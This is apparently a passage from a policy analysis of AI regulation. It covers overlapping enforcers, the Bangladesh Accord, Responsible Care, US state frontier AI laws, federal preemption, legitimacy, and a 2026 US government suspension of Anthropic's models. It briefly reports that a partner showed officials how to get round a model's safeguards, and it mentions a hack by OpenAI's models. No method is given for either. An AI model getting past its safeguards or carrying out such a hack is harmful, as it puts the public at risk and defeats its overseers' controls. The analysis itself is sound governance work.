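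A second authority can help at other points in the enforcement chain too. The developer in the first section had a 10 per cent chance of paying a penalty (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). A second watcher that caught half the violations the first missed would raise detection to 75 per cent and the overall chance to 15 per cent. A second prosecutor who took half the cases the first declined would raise the overall chance by the same amount.

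The gain shrinks when both authorities depend on the same source. Suppose they learn about incidents only from the developer, which discloses 40 per cent of them, and each authority recognizes a breach in 75 per cent of the disclosed cases. Each still has a 30 per cent chance on its own (0.4 × 0.75), but together they have only

0.4 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.25) = 37.5 per cent

Adding authorities can't raise detection above the 40 per cent of breaches that the developer discloses. If each authority recognized every disclosed breach, a second would find nothing more.

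Shared tests have a similar effect. If two testers each catch 30 per cent of dangerous models, and ρ is the correlation between their results, at least one of them catches a dangerous model with probability

0.51 − 0.21ρ

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 40 per cent. When both run the same test and always get the same answer, it falls back to 30 per cent.

Authorities may also check less carefully because they expect another to check. If the chance that each of the two finds a breach falls from 30 to 15 per cent, together they find 28 per cent of breaches, fewer than one careful authority would. If either can halt a release alone, and each wrongly halts 5 per cent of safe models, together they wrongly halt nearly 10 per cent.

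A new authority therefore helps most when it has a source of information that the others lack, such as whistleblowers, cloud providers' records or the organizations whose systems a model has entered.

### From private audits to the Bangladesh Accord

Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people. Western clothing brands had relied on private audits of Bangladeshi factories for years. TÜV Rheinland, the company that certified PIP's breast implants, had audited one of the factories in the building less than a year earlier. But audits of that kind covered working conditions and did not include a structural assessment by an engineer, so more of them would have left the same gap.

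In May 2013, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, as ISHN's *Progress report* (2014) describes. The five-year contract was legally binding, and it gave each party something to do:

- Inspectors who worked for the Accord, and not for the factory or a single brand, examined each building.
- The Accord published their reports and a repair plan for each factory.
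- Inspectors returned to check the repairs.
- Brands had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make them.
- The unions could take a brand that broke its promises to arbitration.

Joint action gave the brands far more influence over a factory than any of them had alone. Suppose a factory needs $300,000 worth of sprinklers and earns $100,000 a year from each of eight brands. Its owner might lose one dissatisfied brand rather than buy the sprinklers. If all eight have to leave together, the factory loses $800,000 a year, and no brand can stay behind to get a lower price.

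Just Style reports that early inspections found 97 per cent of the factories lacked safe means of escape, often because of lockable gates or goods stored in front of exits. In 2016 the unions used their right to arbitration to bring cases in The Hague against two brands over slow repairs at their suppliers. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

By September 2026 the programme covered 248 brands and 1,766 factories with 2.8 million workers, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By the end of June, the RMG Sustainability Council (RSC), which now carries out the inspections, had confirmed the repair of 81 per cent of the 156,325 hazards on record. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) gives much lower rates for some important hazards, with just over half of repairs confirmed for fire alarms and fire suppression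 systems and only 13 per cent for boilers. Factories said they had dealt with 73 per cent of the boiler problems, so inspectors had yet to confirm most of those claims.

Safety also took constant checking. Inspectors found 39 per cent of the hazards on later visits, after the first inspection.

Critics thought progress was too slow. After the Accord and a parallel scheme had been running for four years, NYU Stern (2017) counted only 79 factories that had passed their final inspection. That is a harsh measure, because the factories had an average of about 54 hazards at their first inspection. Even if each hazard had a 95 per cent chance of repair, independently of the others, only 6 per cent of factories (0.95^54) would have completed every repair. But a high average repair rate can still leave workers in danger if the missing item in their building is the fire alarm.

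Factories were not assigned to the Accord at random, so the repair figures can't show how many deaths it prevented. North American companies set up a parallel scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, without unions as partners. The Alliance claimed a 93 per cent repair rate in its final report, according to Just Style. It also cut off factories that refused repairs, so pressure from buyers may explain more of the progress than arbitration does. A third scheme, run by the government, inspected 1,549 other factories. The three schemes mostly divided the industry among themselves, which widened coverage but gave few factories a second independent inspector.

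#### The handover

The Accord could inspect Bangladeshi factories only while Bangladesh allowed it. Just Style reports that a court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office, and that an agreement with the garment manufacturers' association gave it another 281 days. On 1 June 2020 the RSC took over the Accord's staff, equipment and inspections.

Brands and unions governed the Accord in equal numbers. The RSC's board has 18 seats, split equally among brands, unions and manufacturers' associations, according to the International Accord. Factory owners therefore share control of the body that inspects them. The Daily Star reports that the RSC, unlike the Accord, can't legally make brands stop buying from a factory. The brands' binding promises are now in a separate international contract with the unions, which the brands fulfil in Bangladesh by taking part in the RSC.

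The 2026 report suggests that factories still act on inspection findings under the new arrangement. Of 641 boilers with critical faults, factories had repaired 51 per cent, shut down 36 per cent for repair and permanently closed the other 13 per cent. However, regular follow-up inspections of boilers began only in June 2025, five years after the handover.

### Responsible Care, a promise without a penalty

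The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without a binding contract. Its reputation suffered after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and in 1989 its trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's six codes, which contain more than 100 management practices. Every member had to adopt the codes but set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The programme did not require outside checks, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

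King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using records of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated for each plant

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and type

Companies with high relative emissions were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time. The safest reading is that the programme produced no detectable improvement among its members. It is also possible that members reported their emissions more carefully and so appeared to have higher emissions at the start. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that hadn't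 joined.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed 3,278 plants up to 2001 and found a clearer effect in the wrong direction. After accounting statistically for the kinds of company that choose to join, it estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent.

From 2005, members had to be certified by outside bodies. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no clear average effect on emissions, and Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found none on accidents. These findings don't rule out a small benefit, but they are a warning for the White House Accord on AI, which also combines voluntary promises with outside auditors.

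The nuclear industry's own safety body seems to have done better. It twice showed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which could inspect the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". They could check the chemical companies' record only because federal law required every large plant to report the data they used.

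### A contract among buyers of AI

A weak state could encourage buyers of AI to sign something like the Bangladesh Accord. Suppose 20 hospital groups in several countries sign a contract with associations of doctors and patients. The hospitals pay for a joint inspector of AI tools for chest X-rays, publish the results and stop buying any tool that fails until its seller fixes it. If a hospital breaks the agreement, the associations can take it to arbitration. The state has to let the inspector in and enforce the arbitrators' decisions, but it doesn't need its own technical agency.

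This approach fits frontier developers less well. Clothing brands could move their orders among more than a thousand factories, while a bank that wants a leading AI model has only a few suppliers and would lose a lot by boycotting one. The brands also signed only after a disaster made their old audits indefensible.

### Three state laws for the same companies

American states have created several centres of authority over frontier AI by passing their own laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. All three require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect whistleblowers. SB 53 gives developers up to 15 days to report most incidents to California's emergency services office. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours and assigns oversight to a new office in New York's financial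 regulator.

Illinois is the first state to require an annual audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later. Apart from the audits, the three laws are very similar, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

That similarity makes compliance easier. The leading developers operate in all three states, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. But the similarity also means the three states provide less backup than one might expect. SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, and a model that falls outside one law will often fall outside the others. All three states also rely heavily on what developers report about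 themselves.

Even the European Union has some of these gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's AI Act, which found that neither law requires companies to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the other countries they studied. Whistleblowers and the Illinois audits could reveal what company reports leave out, so they probably add more than another reporting duty would.

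The states can also do little to punish a large developer. In Illinois only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum for a first violation is also $1 million in California and New York. The developer in the earlier example saved $200 million by skipping safety tests. If all three states caught it and each collected the maximum for a first violation, it would pay $3 million, or 1.5 per cent of what it saved. Bad publicity or a court order might still deter it, but more watchers can't make up for fines this small.

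### What Congress would displace

President Trump has tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules can displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

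Colorado replaced its AI Act in May with a weaker law, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The state may have had other reasons, but the threat of litigation can weaken an authority even if the challenger would lose.

Congress has a much stronger legal claim to preempt state laws. The main proposal has become narrower over time:

| Version | What it would do to state laws |
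|---|---|
| Draft of June 2026 | Preempt state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar state duties on developers in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting |
| Proposal of November 2026 | Override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people better |

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June version of the draft. The July clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* states. States could still apply general laws, such as the deception laws behind the suits against OpenAI. They could also regulate organizations that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

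Preemption would be especially harmful if the federal definition went out of date. Only a new law could lower the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, so dangerous models could fall below it while states had limited power to regulate them. Courts would have to decide whether states could still set rules for models below the threshold.

The November proposal would largely avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide which law protects people better. A state might demand incident reports within 24 hours, but from only half as many developers as the federal law covers. The state law would then be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. Comparing the laws duty by duty would let the state keep its deadline for the companies it covers, while comparing them as a whole could lead to years of litigation.

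#### One set of rules, many enforcers

The bill would take rule-making power away from the states but let them enforce the federal rules. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a state attorney general could opt in, receive the licensed verifiers' reports and sue a very large developer that broke its duties. The bill sets out what would happen if state and federal officials pursued the same violation:

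- The state notifies the US Attorney General before it sues, unless advance notice isn't feasible.
- The Attorney General can join the state's case.
- If the Attorney General brings a separate case over the same violation, the state's case pauses.
- If a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits, the state's case resumes.

Rules like this for settling conflicts separate a polycentric system from a fragmented one. This one also gives a state a chance to act when federal officials won't. If the federal government pursues half of the violations it knows about, and one state would independently pursue half, the chance that any one of those violations leads to a suit rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

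But the states would mostly read the same verifiers' reports as the federal government. Fifty attorneys general couldn't act on a danger that the verifier had missed and nobody else had reported. The arrangement therefore strengthens the decision step of the enforcement chain more than it strengthens detection.

### One authority or many

Scott Peters, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Suppose the safety work that every state requires costs a developer $10 million a year, and each state's own forms and deadlines add $500,000. Complying in three states would cost $11.5 million a year, and complying in all fifty would cost $35 million. The largest developers could easily afford that, but a smaller one might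 not be able to. Even a large developer couldn't comply with both states if one required it to publish a test that the other required it to keep secret.

Having several authorities can also let a company choose the weakest, as PIP could when it picked one certifier for the whole European market. State frontier laws work differently because a developer has to comply with the law of every state where it does business, even if it moves its office. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), and few developers would give up business in all three to avoid a safety report.

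The same distinction matters for capture. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues that several centres are harder to manipulate than one. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of winning over each of three authorities, independently of the others. If it needs all three, its chance of success is

0.2^3 = 0.8 per cent

If any one of them can approve its model for every market, the chance is

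1 − 0.8^3 = 49 per cent

With a single authority, its chance would have been 20 per cent. More authorities therefore protect the public when a company has to satisfy all of them, but they help the company when it can choose which one to satisfy.

The Illinois audit is the best evidence that states learn from one another. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the federal draft expanded it into a requirement for licensed verifiers. A national law passed a year earlier might not have included an audit.

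Learning whether the audit works will be harder. The same few companies develop models for the whole country, so Illinois can't compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones, as researchers compared polluting plants in Gujarat. It can find out what an audit costs, whether auditors get enough access and what they discover. States could learn more from setting different rules on using AI, because they could compare the results, for example between hospitals in Illinois and Iowa.

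These experiments benefit foreign countries only when they change the model itself. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over how often that happens. A developer can send European customers a full risk assessment and give customers elsewhere much less, because documents are easy to vary. But if a rule leads the developer to make a model safer, building a second, less safe version may not be worth the expense. A ministry in Dhaka may therefore gain more from one American rule that changes a model than from several that only produce reports.

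Congress may soon have to decide how much of AI regulation to make uniform. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible, though they don't expect the midterm elections to end the patchwork. The case for uniformity is strongest for definitions, report formats and deadlines, where differences cost money and seldom produce new information. Enforcement benefits more from overlap, provided that the authorities can impose penalties large enough to matter and have some evidence of their own. Expensive technical work is the hardest part to duplicate, as it is for police forces. But a second laboratory with different methods could still be worth its cost, because authorities that all relied on one laboratory would miss the same problems.

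## Contested authority and legitimacy

A regulator with its own laboratory, plenty of inspectors and good lawyers can still fail because others dispute its right to decide. If its legal authority is so doubtful that courts uphold only 30 per cent of its decisions, a company that breaks a rule has at most a 30 per cent chance of paying a penalty, however many inspectors the regulator hires.

Politicians and judges can also take decisions away from a regulator that has money and evidence. In 2011 the FDA's staff and commissioner concluded that women and girls of any age could safely buy the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step without a prescription. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled them. In 2013 a federal judge found her decision politically motivated and ordered the FDA to lift the age limit.

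The public may also discount a regulator's findings. Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that trust in governments and scientific institutions has fallen sharply across democracies over two decades, and that people increasingly treat expertise as partisan. A regulator that declares a model safe may therefore convince only people who already trusted the regulator.

### Participation, procedure and results

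People accept an authority's decisions for different reasons. In 1999 the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished "input" legitimacy, which comes from citizens taking part, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the governing process between the two.

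| Source of legitimacy | What people ask | How an AI regulator could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Participation (input) | Did we, or people we elected, have a say? | Only the companies it regulates help write its rules |
| Procedure (throughput) | Did officials follow known rules, give reasons and listen? | A company can't find out which standard its model failed |
| Results (output) | Did the decision solve the problem? | Dangerous models stay available, or safe ones disappear |

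Good results can partly make up for weak participation. Hardly anyone votes on aircraft standards, but most passengers accept them because planes seldom crash. Schmidt argues that people barely notice good procedure, but that secrecy or corruption can discredit a decision however popular or effective it is. An AI regulator will find it hard to rely on results, at least for catastrophic risks, because years without a disaster prove little. It therefore depends more on participation and procedure than an aviation regulator does.

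The psychologist Tom Tyler studied whether people are more likely to obey the law when they see the authorities as legitimate. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later. He asked about their dealings with the police and courts and how often they broke everyday laws, such as those on speeding and littering. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for how likely they thought they were to get caught. Their opinion of the authorities depended more on whether officials had treated them fairly than on whether they had got the result they wanted.

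Tyler relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. A company's board may also care less about fair treatment than a driver does. His finding probably matters most for what AI companies do voluntarily, such as showing a regulator a model before release.

### How reputation gave the FDA power

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that much of the FDA's strength comes from its reputation. Companies, doctors, courts and members of Congress each judge whether the agency gets results, protects patients, knows the science and follows proper procedure. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received the application to sell thalidomide and kept asking for better evidence. After doctors linked the drug to birth defects, the *Washington Post* made Kelsey a national hero in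 July 1962, and Congress strengthened the drug laws within months.

An agency with a reputation for expertise can do more than its legal powers alone allow. Judges hesitate to second-guess reviewers they consider expert. Carpenter shows that in the 1950s FDA staff were already weighing whether drugs worked, before a 1962 law required companies to prove it.

Reputation can also make an agency too cautious, because the public sees the victims of a drug the FDA should have refused but seldom sees those who died waiting for one it delayed. A reputation also takes decades to build, and a secret testing programme may never build one, because outsiders wouldn't know even if its officials judged 19 out of 20 models correctly.

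### The American government takes control of releases

In 2026 the United States began testing frontier models in secret. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a draft order in late May. President Trump said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June.

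Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

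Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners, a term the order never defines. Many people had taken the period as a review before public release. The order also doesn't limit how long the partners can have exclusive access to a model, so the public could wait indefinitely.

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls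 on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and that access to Fable began to return the next day.

OpenAI had a new model, GPT-5.6, ready while the controls were in force. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad release by 8 July.

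In July the administration also began deciding which organizations could use the newest models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official said the government does not approve private companies' releases.

The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and whether a participating developer may share a model with foreign governments. Whether sharing is allowed matters to any country hoping to rely on Britain's tests. The framework does exclude open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework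 means for China* (2026), so it does not cover the Chinese models that anyone can download.

### Licensing without a statute

A business in effect needs a licence if officials decide when it may sell a product and can punish it for selling sooner. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has such a system for frontier models, although Congress never voted for it. No single step amounts to licensing, but after 12 June OpenAI knew what could happen to a company that refused a request.

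*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion as the left-leaning Center for American Progress. It adds that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for a licence. Drug companies also face a veto, but they agree with the FDA beforehand on what their trials have to show.

The legal basis for the June letter was also weak, though not absurd. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls it plausible on its face and says it was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence from that moment and skips public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems:

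- The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from everywhere.
- Sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

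The Commerce Department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, so access does transfer the technology. But in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a ruling would probably have come too late to help anyone who had lost access.

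The administration's motives were harder to trust because of its history with Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February, and Anthropic was fighting the designation in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the June order. The Center for American Progress accepts that the order may have been justified. But without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it was a security measure or a punishment.

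The same secrecy could hide later abuses, though the two described here are predictions. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other party's. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* quotes a scholar who worries that the review could be used to pressure developers over lawful content.

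### The case for acting fast

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has given the government's version. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, showed officials how to get round Fable's safeguards. The officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that an official told reporters export controls were a last resort after hours of "begging". *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

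If the danger was real, a month of consultation would have given attackers a month to use the model. Suppose that suspending a safe model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that leaving a dangerous one running does $500 million of damage a day. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, suspending it is better when

q × $500 million > (1 − q) × $20 million

which is true whenever q is above about 4 per cent. After a convincing demonstration, an official could easily put q higher than that, and would be right to suspend the model first and investigate afterwards. But if a few days of testing bring q down to 1 per cent, each further day of suspension costs $19.8 million on average and prevents only $5 million of damage. The argument for a quick start is therefore also an argument for a quick review.

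It also assumes that suspending the model prevents the damage. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, attackers could switch to GPT-5.5, and suspending Fable for everyone would achieve very little. Sacks said the same technique made a cyberweapon operable. The government published nothing that would let outsiders judge which account was right.

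In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames the lack of a standard way to evaluate a model's security risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. With both, officials might have restricted Fable's help with software flaws while leaving the rest of it running.

Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, although it thought the process unfair, so a government that can make strong legal threats can get compliance without much legitimacy. Voluntary cooperation may suffer later. Anthropic had worked with the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and this did not protect it, so another developer might decide to show officials as little as possible. So far, fear seems to be making developers more cooperative, as OpenAI's behaviour in June suggests. But the Congressional Research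 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

### Who writes the rules elsewhere

Governments with few experts often let others draft their AI policies. Chowdhury and Das report that Nigeria's 2025 AI strategy followed a Google report that recommended cloud computing as the first choice, which benefits Google's cloud business. Google also committed $2.1 million to developing the strategy. Nigerians can't easily tell whether the advice was meant to suit them or Google, though cloud computing may well be sensible for a country with few data centres. A company could also later object to a rule it helped write.

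Aid agencies have less to gain commercially. Germany's development agency and UNESCO advised Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh. Ghana launched its AI strategy in October 2023, but its cabinet did not approve it until February 2026, so outside help with the text did not produce quick political support. Rwanda has remained protective of its control over its data, which suggests a government can take foreign advice without giving up its own priorities.

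Officials in rich countries also hear mostly from industry. Chatham House cites reports that digital companies spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50 per cent more than four years earlier. But European officials can also consult universities, consumer groups and their own specialists, while a ministry with a dozen generalists may have only the company's draft.

In Europe, private standards bodies turn the AI Act's general duties into technical requirements, and a system that follows an officially recognized standard is legally presumed to comply. These bodies have already missed their deadline, and Chowdhury and Das reported in April that the bodies were aiming for late 2026. Some of the choices they face are political. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and in both groups a tool approves 90 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent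 of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Applicants approved | 760 | 550 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 5 per cent | 18 per cent |

The tool meets a standard that requires equal error rates in both groups, but fails one that requires equal approval rates and another that requires approved borrowers in both groups to carry the same risk. When the groups repay at different rates, no imperfect tool can satisfy all three. A legislature could choose among the three standards in one sentence and leave the measurement to the committee's engineers.

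Citizens should at least be able to read the finished standards. In a 2024 ruling on a toy safety case, the Court of Justice of the European Union found an overriding public interest in access to such standards because they form part of EU law. The ruling makes it possible for the public to criticize a standard, but does not give them a role in writing it.

### What fair procedure costs in speed

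A *statute* takes the longest to produce, but most of the delay comes before any emergency. Congress could spend two years on a law that lets an official suspend a model in an hour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the June letter. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would provide this kind of legal basis. The statute should specify who decides and on what grounds, but leave technical definitions, which go out of date quickly, to rules that officials can update. The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override a restriction, but that could put a dangerous model back in use for political reasons.

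Publishing reasons would take perhaps a day. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recommends that Commerce explain the threat, what would remove it, and whether other models are likely to share it. Officials could withhold the technique itself until the developer has fixed the flaw. For the classified benchmark, they could publish the subjects and the pass mark but not the questions. Developers would then know what they had to achieve, although attackers would also learn a little about where to look.

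The harm from an *appeal* depends on whether it suspends the order. If it does, as with fines in Ireland, a company with good lawyers could keep a dangerous model running for years. If the order stays in force, the government loses no time, but a mistaken order would cost a developer in the earlier example up to $200 million over a ten-day appeal. American law has a precedent for faster review in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to carry the burden of proof there. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing of model weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The government could issue an emergency order with immediate effect but have to defend it within five days before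 a judge with technical advisers.

A time limit on emergency powers requires officials to justify a restriction again, instead of waiting for the company to persuade them to lift it. This adds to their work while they are still investigating. A real danger may also outlast the deadline, so they need a way to renew the order. But renewal can become routine. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979, and American export controls rested on emergency powers for long periods. A renewal should therefore require new evidence and the agreement of someone outside the agency.

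Involving *affected groups* slows rule-making the most. The June order gave officials 60 days to design the framework and mentioned only AI developers as partners. A 30-day public consultation would have taken half that time, but hospitals, small developers and civil liberties groups could have raised problems before the rules applied to anyone. Companies can dominate a consultation too, so a government may need to pay for other groups' experts. Participation can also make a regulator faster. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because it was approving drugs too slowly. Partly because of their pressure, the agency gave patients a larger role, and in 1992 it introduced accelerated approval based on surrogate end points.

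None of these remedies would automatically protect people abroad. The June order targeted foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections and may struggle to sue in American courts. A health ministry in Dhaka that depended on Fable would have lost access overnight. It could ask for advance notice in its contract, but Anthropic itself had only hours' notice. Keeping a second supplier in another country, or a downloadable model on its own computers, would protect the ministry better.
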